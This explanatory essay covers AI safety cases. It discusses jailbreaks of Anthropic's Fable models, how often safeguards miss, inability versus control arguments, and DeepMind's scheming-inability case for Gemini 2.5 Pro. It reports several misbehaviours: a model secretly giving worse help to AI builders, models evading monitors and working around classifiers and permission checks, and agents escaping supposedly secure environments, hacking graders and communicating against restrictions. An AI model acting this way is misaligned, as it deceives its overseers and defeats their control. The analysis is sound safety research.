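Many of the outside results come from tests on a stand-in for Fable 5. Participants in the public competition and most of the outside firms attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards. Anthropic had to train a different probe for Opus 4.8, because a probe reads the internal activity of one particular model. Competitors also lacked the programming access they needed to automate their attacks. These results are useful evidence about the general design, but AISI's results and those of the private competition bear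 more directly on Fable 5 because they come from tests of the safeguards as released.

### Suspension and return

Three days after the release, the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

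Anthropic accepts that its safeguards were meant to block this behaviour, but says it was routine defensive work, which the safeguards covered only as a precaution. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the suspension, objected that one narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and said that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

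Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing Fable 5 with other available models is a reasonable way to test whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. The comparison doesn't measure how often the safeguards fail. In a safety case, the claim "Fable 5 cannot be used to find vulnerabilities" would have been false whatever other models could do, but the claim "Fable 5 adds nothing to what attackers can already do" might still have been true.

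On 26 June, a group of American organisations received approval to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The 99% figure is for a technique that Anthropic knew about and had trained against, so the block rate for an unknown technique could be much lower.

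### How the system changed between June and November

When Fable 5 returned in July, its weights were the same as in June, so the scores for Mythos 5 with safeguards off were still valid. But Fable 5's safeguards had changed, so its June results were for a system that the public could no longer use. Another safeguard had changed earlier. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse help to people building advanced AI, without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced this with an open refusal or a fallback, and amended the system card on 11 June. Anthropic updates classifiers and system prompts on a different schedule from its models, so it calls some of its safety results for Fable 5 "a point-in-time snapshot".

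New weights followed on 1 September. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 98.0% of the Firefox trials, up from 88.4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company widened Fable 5.1's safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, because the model was more capable. At the same time, Anthropic began letting all users look for flaws in source code, which it thinks helps defenders more than attackers.

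Safeguards can also lower a system's score on work they aren't meant to restrict. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a coding benchmark because Fable's cyber safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. Judging the model's coding ability from Fable's score would therefore underestimate it.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current pair, released on 9 November, again share one underlying model. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Enterprise customers can also use it without joining the cyber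 programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and tracks repairs. The same weights therefore have at least three deployments: Fable, Mythos for organisations granted access, and Mythos within Claude Security.

Pogorelec also reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. The drop in blocks is not evidence for or against that claim. Suppose an old classifier blocked 410 requests, of which 400 were harmless and 10 harmful, and a new one blocks 184 of the same requests. Those 184 could include all 10 harmful requests or only 4 of them. Evaluators therefore need to run the classifier on requests they already know to be harmful. Anthropic did this for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers did so well that the test could no longer distinguish them from perfect ones.

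### The arithmetic of a safeguard that sometimes fails

End-to-end tests of a good safeguard produce few successes, so evaluators often measure the model and the safeguard separately and then combine the results. Suppose that the payments agent, with no restrictions, erases the replica database in 40% of attempts. In a separate test, the firm's safeguard misses 1% of attempts. The chance of harm on each attempt is:

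*P(harm) = P(success without the safeguard) × P(miss, given that the attempt would succeed)*

If misses are independent of success, the second factor is 1%, and harm follows in 0.4% of attempts. But the safeguard may be worst at detecting the attempts that would succeed. Out of 1,000 attempts, 400 would succeed and the safeguard misses 10. If all 10 misses are among the 400, the second factor is 2.5%, and harm follows in 1% of attempts.

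If *h* is the chance of harm on each attempt, the chance of at least one harm in *n* independent attempts is *1 − (1 − h)ⁿ*. The table gives results for 500 attempts.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent of success | 87% | 2 |
| Every miss falls on an attempt that would succeed | 99% | 5 |
| A 1% chance that the safeguard is off for the whole period, and no misses otherwise | 1% | 2 |
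| Misses are independent of success, and the firm shuts the agent down at the first block | 0.4% | 0.004 |

The third row describes a single fault, such as a mistake in the filter's settings, that affects every attempt. The chance of any harm is much lower than in the first row, but if the fault occurs, the agent will succeed about 200 times on average. The chance of at least one harm matters most for a database, which the firm can lose only once. The average number of harms is the same in both rows, and it matters more when harms add up, as with stolen records.

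The last row shows how much the firm's response to a block matters. In the first row, the agent makes 500 attempts, although the safeguard blocks nearly all of them. If the firm stops the agent at the first block, the agent will probably get only one attempt.

Shutting the agent down at the first block also makes the safeguard easier to test. Without the shutdown, staying below Clymer and colleagues' limit of 0.1% over 500 attempts would require the firm's safeguard to miss no more than about one attempt in 200,000, assuming misses are independent. Demonstrating this would take about 600,000 catches in a row. With the shutdown, a miss rate of about one in 400 is enough, which about 1,200 catches in a row would support. The benefit disappears if engineers dismiss the alarm as false and restart the agent. Frequent false alarms therefore reduce safety as well as convenience, because they make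 engineers more likely to do this.

To avoid assuming independence, evaluators can record the unrestricted runs in which the agent succeeded and test the safeguard on those recordings. The share it misses is the second factor in the formula. The recordings don't show how the agent would respond to being blocked. In real use, it might give up or try something else, so the firm still needs some live runs.

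### When one cause defeats several safeguards

Suppose the firm adds an engineer who reviews whatever the filter lets through, and that engineers miss one destructive change in ten. If the filter and the engineer fail independently, 0.1% of destructive changes get past both. But they may well miss the same changes, since a long and confusing change is hard for either of them to judge. If the engineer misses everything the filter misses, the rate stays at the filter's 1%. The firm can measure how much the engineer adds by testing reviewers on destructive changes that the filter missed, rather than on a random sample.

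How the safeguards are connected also affects how much they miss. In the firm's design, either safeguard can stop a change. In Fable 5's two-stage cyber safeguard, the second stage sees only what the probe passes on, so both have to work for the pair to block anything. If each of two stages misses 1% independently, a design in which either can block misses 0.01%, while one that needs both misses about 2%. The second design avoids a full check on all traffic and lets the second stage correct the first one's false alarms, but the first stage has to be very sensitive. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and keeps customers' traffic for 30 days so that it can look for misuse afterwards.

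### Why a more capable model can change the miss rate

When the payments firm moves its agent to a newer model, it should measure the miss rate again as well as the success rate, because the old miss rate of 1% came from the old model's attempts and the new model's may look different. If success without restrictions rises from 40% to 80%, harm would follow in 0.8% of attempts, assuming independence and a miss rate that is still 1%.

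A better model may need fewer steps to complete a destructive task, which gives a monitor fewer chances to catch it. Suppose that a monitor has a 10% chance of detecting something wrong at each step. It would miss a 50-step attempt about 0.5% of the time, but a 20-step attempt about 12% of the time. A better model may also write code that is harder for a weaker monitor to follow.

A model may also be better at avoiding notice. Anthropic tests this with LinuxArena, in which a model tries to carry out a hidden task while a monitor watches. Mythos 5.1 performed 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. By then, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.6, the model behind its main monitor, with the stronger Opus 4.8. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in 22% of attempts without written reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded in up to 15% against the old monitor.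 The better monitor therefore offset much of the model's improvement, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more able to undermine its oversight than Mythos Preview was at release.

Those rates come from tests in which the model was told to be stealthy, so they don't show how often it would try in ordinary work. In pilot use, Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, apparently to finish what the user had asked for. The monitoring may have missed other cases.

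A new model could also lower the miss rate, for example by refusing destructive requests more reliably or explaining its actions more clearly to reviewers. The payments firm can't know which way the rate will move until it repeats the test with the new model. If misses rose to 3% and success without restrictions doubled, harm would follow in 2.4% of attempts, six times as often as before, even though the firm hadn't changed any filter or permission.

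## Safety arguments from inability and from control

The developer has to supply an argument for why a miss rate or a test score shows that a deployment is safe. Clymer and colleagues divide such arguments into four types, which they explain with an analogy in which the AI system is a robber and the harm is the theft of a diamond.

Four kinds of safety argument can be illustrated with a diamond that a robber might steal. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe even without a lock because the robber is a baby who can't walk yet. In a control argument, the robber is a skilled thief, and the diamond is safe because the thief is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could take the diamond but is firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security service and accepts its manager's word that the diamond is safe. With AI, the manager would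 be another AI system, and the developer would first have to show that its judgements are honest and at least as good as those of human experts.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the four types in that order as AI systems improve. They rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working for very capable systems. A system that could do half of the cognitive work in a large economy, for example, would probably have some dangerous abilities. Researchers don't agree on how to demonstrate a model's good intentions, so Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, advise against resting a safety case mainly on trustworthiness arguments. Safety cases therefore have to rely mostly on inability and control.

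### The premises of an inability argument

Slightly reordered, Clymer and colleagues' standard inability argument has six premises:

1. A red team (people who play the part of attackers) has identified ways in which users or the AI system could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team is about as good at finding such ways as the users and the system are.
3. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful plans. A system that fails them could not carry out the plans.
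4. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
5. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's ability to do the tasks.
6. The system will remain unable to do them throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.

The developer concludes that the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. None of the premises involves a filter, password or reviewer, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

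A proxy task must be something the harmful plan requires. In one plan on Clymer and colleagues' list, an AI system copies itself across the internet and earns money there. Their proxy task is to use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs. A system that can't do this is unlikely to support itself online. Passing the test defeats the inability argument but doesn't show that the system is dangerous, because it may still be far from supporting itself.

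Clymer and colleagues think the fifth premise needs more research. They prefer fine-tuning on human demonstrations to reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning strengthens successful behaviour but doesn't directly teach a model to search for it intelligently. But fine-tuning on demonstrations can also make a model score below its ability. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by writing simulations. If evaluators train it on exact mathematical solutions, it may stop writing simulations and score worse than it could have.

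The sixth premise is difficult to justify for a system that keeps learning. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a model trained on hundreds of conversations with biology professors might fill gaps in its knowledge of how to make a weapon. The developer can leave a wide margin between the system's scores and the dangerous level, or keep testing the system and withdraw it if necessary. Withdrawal works only if nobody else has the weights, so a developer who relies on it is already assuming some control.

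### The cyber template

The AI Security Institute points out that developers implicitly make an inability argument whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written with researchers from the institute, sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It defines inability as being incapable of something "even absent any safeguards".

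Goemans and colleagues' main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide the risk into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the system helps a person with some technical skill but no security expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Here, "helps" means raising the person's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up, and the developer has to show that the system can't do this.

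The developer needs to examine only the easiest risk models, assuming that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption is less reliable for AI systems than for people, because the tasks that are easiest for people aren't always easiest for AI systems.

Evaluators next choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To set the thresholds, evaluators can measure how well people at each level do with only internet search. They then run the system on the challenges, alone or with human participants, and compare its results with the thresholds. They must also rule out sandbagging and poor elicitation as reasons for a low score.

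Each step has side-claims, which state its assumptions. For example, one side-claim is that the challenges are realistic enough for failing them to imply that the system can't find real flaws. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or step. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the system does badly on. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer never lists them. A state may also have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training data than anything the evaluators have. An outside check on the choice of tasks would help with the first problem, and cautious thresholds would partly compensate for the last.

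Novel attacks need different treatment, because nobody can write proxy tasks for an attack that nobody has thought of. Here the developer offers evidence that it will watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues criticise this evidence for coming without an argument. The evidence concerns what the developer will notice and do rather than what the system is unable to do, so even this template for an inability argument depends partly on control. It largely fails for published weights, which nobody can take offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm may arrive faster than a developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

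*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) offers a shorter sketch, in which a developer names several capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an inability case. Such cases are becoming harder to make in cybersecurity. By July 2026, models' hacking skills were becoming too strong for the tests to measure, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). A test that a model passes easily can't support a claim of inability. For a model like Mythos 5, which wrote full exploits in most of its Firefox trials, a developer would have to argue from something other than inability.

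### The ability claim inside a control argument

A control argument, in its simplest form, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. While the restrictions hold, neither the users nor the agent can cause the harm.
2. The restrictions will hold throughout the deployment window.
3. So neither the users nor the agent will cause the harm during that window.

The first premise is still a claim about ability. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the agent could not cause harm even without the deployment restrictions, while in a control argument the developer claims only that it cannot do so under them. Balesni and colleagues therefore call control arguments "a form of inability arguments" that take deployment measures into account.

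To support the first premise, the developer needs the same kind of evidence as before, but about a different task. The payments firm has to determine whether its agent can get a command that erases a database to the database without the password, or past the reviewers, rather than whether the agent can write the command. Elicitation matters as much as before, because a model that hides its skill at misleading reviewers would undermine this argument, just as one that hides its hacking skill would undermine an inability argument.

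Some control arguments also contain an inability claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant whose unrestricted model would help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore can't argue from inability and argues instead that safeguards keep the risk below a threshold. The tests of these safeguards cover only one route to harm, so the developer also has to claim that the assistant can't raise the risk above the threshold by any other route. The evidence for this claim is an expert assessment of capability evaluations, as it would be in an inability argument.

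Balesni and colleagues apply both kinds of argument to scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They divide the probability of harm into three factors:

*P(harm) = P(it can scheme) × P(it schemes, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)*

A developer can argue that the last factor would be low without any control measures ("harm inability") or that the measures make it low ("harm control").

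The line between inability and control arguments is not always clear. Balesni and colleagues allow a harm inability argument to be limited to a particular deployment. Their example is a superhumanly persuasive model that can't persuade anyone because it is used to sort items into categories, with no space to write out its reasoning. They count this as inability because nobody set up the deployment to prevent harm. But limiting a model to printing categories is a deployment restriction whatever the motive, and the claim becomes false when someone lets the model write sentences. For a reader who wants to know how long the claim will hold, this is therefore a control argument.

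Refusal training is also hard to classify. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues list it as a safeguard, while Clymer and colleagues give resistance to jailbreaks as an example of trustworthiness. A developer who treats refusals as a form of control has to show that attackers can't get past them. Treating them as evidence of trustworthiness is usually harder to justify, because the developer has to show that the model will keep behaving well in situations unlike the tests.

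### Testing what a control argument assumes

The two premises contain several assumptions. The restrictions must cover every route to the harm, work as the developer describes, stay in place, and not all fail together. Somebody capable enough must also have tried to get past them.

The payments firm assumes that there are only two routes to its production database. It is hard to show that a list of routes is complete, and Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed procedure for doing so. Several agents found unlisted routes in 2026. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposedly secure. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI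 agents that hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions on communication. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside reviewers tested the monitoring and found gaps in its coverage.

A developer can rely less on a complete list of routes by placing a restriction where the routes meet. At the payments firm, every deletion command has to be carried out by the database, whichever route it takes. If the database delays every deletion by 48 hours, the delay covers routes through a forgotten password, a stolen token or a badly reviewed script, as well as routes that nobody has thought of. The firm then has to make sure that the agent can't shorten the delay. It also needs another way to stop the agent from copying customer records, because delaying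 deletions doesn't prevent copying.

Even when a restriction covers the right route, it may not work in deployment as it did in the test. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues ask the developer to show that the tested safeguards were no stronger than the deployed ones in any way that matters. In their own example, both systems get repairs against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, but the tested system also gets them after every third successful request. They defend this difference by citing experts' view that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. That may be right, but the safety case now also depends on a claim about how novices work.

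"Working" also doesn't have to mean blocking everything. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues treat safeguards as something that costs an attacker time. Suppose that a novice would make *Q* requests a day to an unrestricted assistant, and that getting *r* answers from the restricted one takes an extra *E(r)* days of evading safeguards. Then:

*p_restricted(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)*

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt of a given length succeeds. For example, without safeguards, a novice who gets three answers a day might have a 20% chance of success after 30 days and 90 answers. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, he reaches that 20% chance only after 90 days. The safeguards reduce harm to the extent that people give up before then. The developer finds the risk the assistant adds by subtracting the risk that would exist without it.

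Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They also say this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. This applies to the payments firm because one command can erase its database. Making an attacker spend longer on each request would give it little protection.

Several safeguards are better than one only if they don't fail at the same time. Clymer and colleagues list reasons why an agent and the AI monitors watching it might fail together. The monitors may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data, or the agent may find a strategy that none of them detects. A jailbreak or a trigger phrase planted during training may affect both the agent and its monitors. The models may also all behave well until they have a good opportunity to misbehave.

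Some of these causes are easier to address than others. A developer can train monitors on different data and measure whether their mistakes still coincide. It can also lock out users who keep trying jailbreaks. Showing that models aren't waiting for an opportunity is much harder. If the monitor is itself an AI model, the developer must also argue that the monitor is trustworthy, so a control argument can contain a trustworthiness argument. At the payments firm, the common cause might be an administrator who can both change the filter's settings and approve the agent's changes.

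A red team's failure to get past the restrictions is reassuring only if the team is at least as capable as the adversary it stands in for. When the adversaries are human, a developer can do a lot to meet this condition. In the example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, the adversaries are novices with less than $30,000. The developer hires testers with a record of evading safeguards, gives them at least the resources a novice would have, and pays them well for success. The testers own no shares in the company, so they don't gain from an early release.

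Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that the red team is a better adversary than the model itself. In 2024 they thought it plausible that it would be, because a red team can learn from its failures, read the company's security plans and get help from weaker AI systems that it trusts. A model would usually have no second chance, since people would catch its first failed attempt. But this assumes that somebody notices the failure and stops the model, which the payments firm has to check separately. Clymer and colleagues also doubt that red teams will keep up once models can get around restrictions in ways that no human tester would think of.

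Restrictions can also weaken after the tests. Reviewers tend to become less careful after a long time without an incident, so Balesni and colleagues recommend regular simulated attacks. Restrictions don't work against someone who steals the weights, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends securing the weights as well. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer make a control argument that covers everyone who uses the model.

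Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues allow the developer one month to correct a deployment that is becoming too risky. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, partly because each attempt at harm takes so long. A month to respond would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. As evidence that the safeguards will stay in place, they suggest that nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to remove them. This leaves out people inside the organisation, such as the payments firm's manager, who has a good reason to give the agent the password.

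### From "it cannot do this as deployed" to "the safeguards are unnecessary"

Suppose that the payments firm's finance director wants to save money on reviews and argues:

1. As deployed, the agent cannot erase the customer database.
2. If an agent cannot do something, safeguards against its doing that thing are unnecessary.
3. So the safeguards against the agent's erasing the database are unnecessary.

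The word "cannot" has a different meaning in each premise. In the first, it means that the agent cannot erase the database with the safeguards in place. The second premise is true only if "cannot" means that the agent would be unable to do the thing even without safeguards, because safeguards that are preventing an action are still needed. If we use the second meaning throughout, the argument is valid but its first premise is false, since the agent could erase the database if it had the password.

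Readers can make the same mistake with safety standards. To justify one of Anthropic's early standards, Clymer and colleagues briefly argue that AI systems are probably safe if (1) they cannot replicate autonomously, or (2) their weights are secure and the developer monitors the systems well enough. If a system fails to replicate only because the monitoring stops it, a careless reader could count this as meeting the first condition and conclude that the monitoring is optional. Like a capability threshold, the first condition has to refer to what the system could do without such restrictions.

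Present ability is the right thing to measure when deciding whether a deployment needs more protection. The finance director could reasonably reply that he only meant *further* safeguards, since an agent that can't erase the database now doesn't need another filter. But he wanted to cut the existing safeguards, and the agent's present inability is a reason to keep them.

He has a better reply if he considers only one safeguard. Suppose tests show that the agent still can't erase the database with the filter off, because it lacks the password and the reviewers reject destructive changes. Then the filter does seem unnecessary, given the other restrictions. But a second test might show the same about the reviewers, given the filter. If the firm relied on both results and removed both safeguards, it would be running a system that nobody had tested. A spare safeguard is also useful in case another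 one fails. Cars have separate brakes for this reason, even though they can stop with one disconnected.

A sound argument for omitting safeguards needs an inability premise, which is the claim that the model could not do the harmful task even with the safeguards removed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses its measures against misuse as applying to models with dangerous capabilities. A developer with good evidence that its model lacks those capabilities has a good reason not to add the measures.

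### From "the model could do this" to "the deployment is dangerous"

A security tester at the firm might make the opposite mistake:

1. The model could erase the customer database if it had the production password.
2. Erasing the database would be a serious harm.
3. So the firm's deployment of the model is dangerous.

This argument is missing a premise. Its first premise is about a deployment in which the agent has the password, but its conclusion is about one in which the agent doesn't. To connect them, the tester has to add that the agent is likely enough to get the password, or find another way in, while the firm is using the agent.

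Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of the harm's probability and severity. The tester has identified a hazard and drawn a conclusion about risk. A nuclear plant always has some risk of a radioactive spill, because it needs radioactive material to work. Its engineers reduce the risk as far as they reasonably can, and then somebody has to decide whether to accept what remains. The example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues has the same form, since the model is dangerous without its safeguards and the developer argues that the deployment is still acceptable.

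The tester's best reply is that abilities last longer than restrictions. Managers give out passwords, filters miss things and thieves copy weights, but the model remains just as capable. When the harm is severe enough, even a small chance that the restrictions will fail is too much. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the model would almost certainly cause one if its restrictions failed. The developer then has to be about 99.9% sure that the restrictions will hold for the whole deployment window, and few developers could justify that confidence.

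This reply is strong for catastrophic harms, and it may well justify refusing some deployments. But it adds the missing premise, an estimate of how likely the restrictions are to fail, and the tester still has to make that estimate for the deployment in question. At the payments firm, she could start by searching the agent's machine for forgotten passwords, as the PocketOS case suggests. If she finds one, her conclusion is right, and the firm should revoke that password before the agent's next job.

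For a model with published weights, the missing premise is much easier to establish, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without its restrictions. If such a model could help a novice build a weapon, the main remaining question is how much it would add to the help already available elsewhere.

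## Google DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming while people inside the company used it, and presented this as an inability argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the case step by step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Their review helps to show that the argument depends on a deployment restriction, which is ordinary oversight by the company's staff.

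### Two abilities that a scheming model would need

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Phuong and colleagues avoided the difficult task of showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not misaligned. They supposed that it was, and asked what else it would need in order to do serious damage. In outline, they argued:

1. To cause severe harm in this deployment, a misaligned model would need at least basic situational awareness.
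2. It would also need stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
4. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this deployment, even if it were misaligned.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines situational awareness as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the deployment setting, and stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight. The company was concerned that a model might sabotage code, research, or decisions (by misleading the people who make them).

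The argument is valid, because a model that lacks a necessary ability can't cause the harm, but it depends on both abilities being necessary. If a model lacks only situational awareness, and its instructions happen to tell it everything it would otherwise have to work out, it could cause harm without that ability. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend showing that the model lacks both abilities, so that the conclusion still holds if there is a mistake about one of them.

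### Sixteen tests

Phuong and colleagues used eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In "Max Tokens", one of the awareness tests, a settings file severely limits how much text the agent can produce at a time, but the task needs a longer answer. The agent can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing its own settings.

In a stealth test called "Strategic Rule Breaking", the agent answers customer support tickets and can work faster by breaking the rules. Another program occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the agent has to work out how much it can get away with. Other stealth tests ask the model to hide evidence of its actions, to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor doesn't recognise it, and to influence a person's decision without them noticing.

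Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tests of covering its tracks and evading the monitor, which Barrett and colleagues consider the two most informative stealth tests. The decision test was less reassuring, because models swayed people undetected 35% to 56% of the time. Phuong and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for scheming. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Google DeepMind describes this as broadly similar to the performance of the Gemini 2.5 models.

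### The oversight inside the inability claim

Phuong and colleagues justify the high bar in Premise 2 by analogy with employees. They say that companies' checks on employees' work have historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If a company watches an AI system equally closely, the system would have to be as good at avoiding notice as those people to do the same.

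The required level of stealth therefore depends on the company's oversight. If engineers stopped reading the code that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, the model would need much less stealth to evade oversight, and it might already have that much. Premise 2 would then be false, even though the model's test scores would be the same.

Suppose the payments firm's agent can slip a destructive change past a hurried reviewer but not a careful one. As long as its reviewers are careful, the firm could truthfully say that the agent lacks the stealth to erase the customer database. But once the manager gives the agent the production password, the agent can erase the database without stealth.

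Goemans and colleagues count a model as unable only if it would be unable without safeguards. By that standard, Phuong and colleagues made a control argument, because they claim both that the model can't get past oversight of a certain strength and that the company's oversight will be at least that strong.

Barrett and colleagues noticed this on first reading and listed "inability vs control" among the points they would have developed with more time. They also noticed that the main claim covers all severe harm from a misaligned model, although most of the argument is about harm through scheming. They took the broad wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, oversight matters even more to the case than premise 2 suggests, because it also has to catch mistakes.

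Phuong and colleagues acknowledged many of the inability case's weaknesses. Their defeaters included that AI agents can act faster than people and have more opportunities to cause harm, and that a model might write code too advanced for its reviewers to understand. Staff may also be unable to check large volumes of AI-written code as closely as they check a colleague's, and a company may choose weaker oversight to save money. In each of these situations, a model would need less stealth than a person. Phuong and colleagues still expected the inability case to hold in the near future, but they did not estimate how likely these problems were.

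The reviewers add that a model may help write the monitoring, logging and testing software that the company uses to oversee AI. A small flaw in that software might do no harm for months, until a more capable model exploited it. Oversight of current models would then depend partly on whether earlier models had done this work honestly.

### What the reviewers could not find out

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and Google DeepMind could comment on a draft, but the two sides had little other contact. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. It requires a safety case to connect each claim to its evidence through a stated argument, and to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

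The reviewers first read the case separately so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out their own routes to severe harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote arguments against the conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural tendency to look for support. Their objections show that the case doesn't establish its conclusion, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

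The most basic problem was that the reviewers couldn't tell which system the case covered. "AI model X" might mean the network alone, or the network with its scaffolding, memory, tools and monitors. The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic internal deployment with eleven components, including the people who assign and check the work. In their view, Google DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model.

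That is a little too strong, at least for the later tests, since Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro scaffolding that helped it reason and plan. But testing a model with scaffolding still isn't the same as testing a deployed agent. A deployed agent with memory may learn about its surroundings over many sessions. It may also avoid notice by splitting a harmful plan into steps that look harmless individually. A system can therefore have more awareness and stealth than its model showed in a test.

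The case also left "internal deployment" unclear. It could mean a few research teams at Google DeepMind, or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Chrome and Android. A bad change to Android would have very different consequences from one to a research tool. The case didn't define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

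These gaps matter because premise 2 is about a specific deployment. How much stealth the model would need depends on who checks its work, how quickly they can intervene and what it can access.

### How much the test results support

To weigh the evidence, Barrett and colleagues asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Suppose a model without stealth fails a cover-up test 95% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail only 20% of the time, a failure is nearly five times as likely from a model without stealth, so it is good evidence that the model lacks stealth. But if stealthy models often mishandle the test's tools and fail 80% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.2, and a failure is very weak evidence.

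The reviewers thought that any real figures would be too subjective, so they used verbal ratings:

| Claim | Support for stealth | Support for situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good stand-in for the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in a way that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

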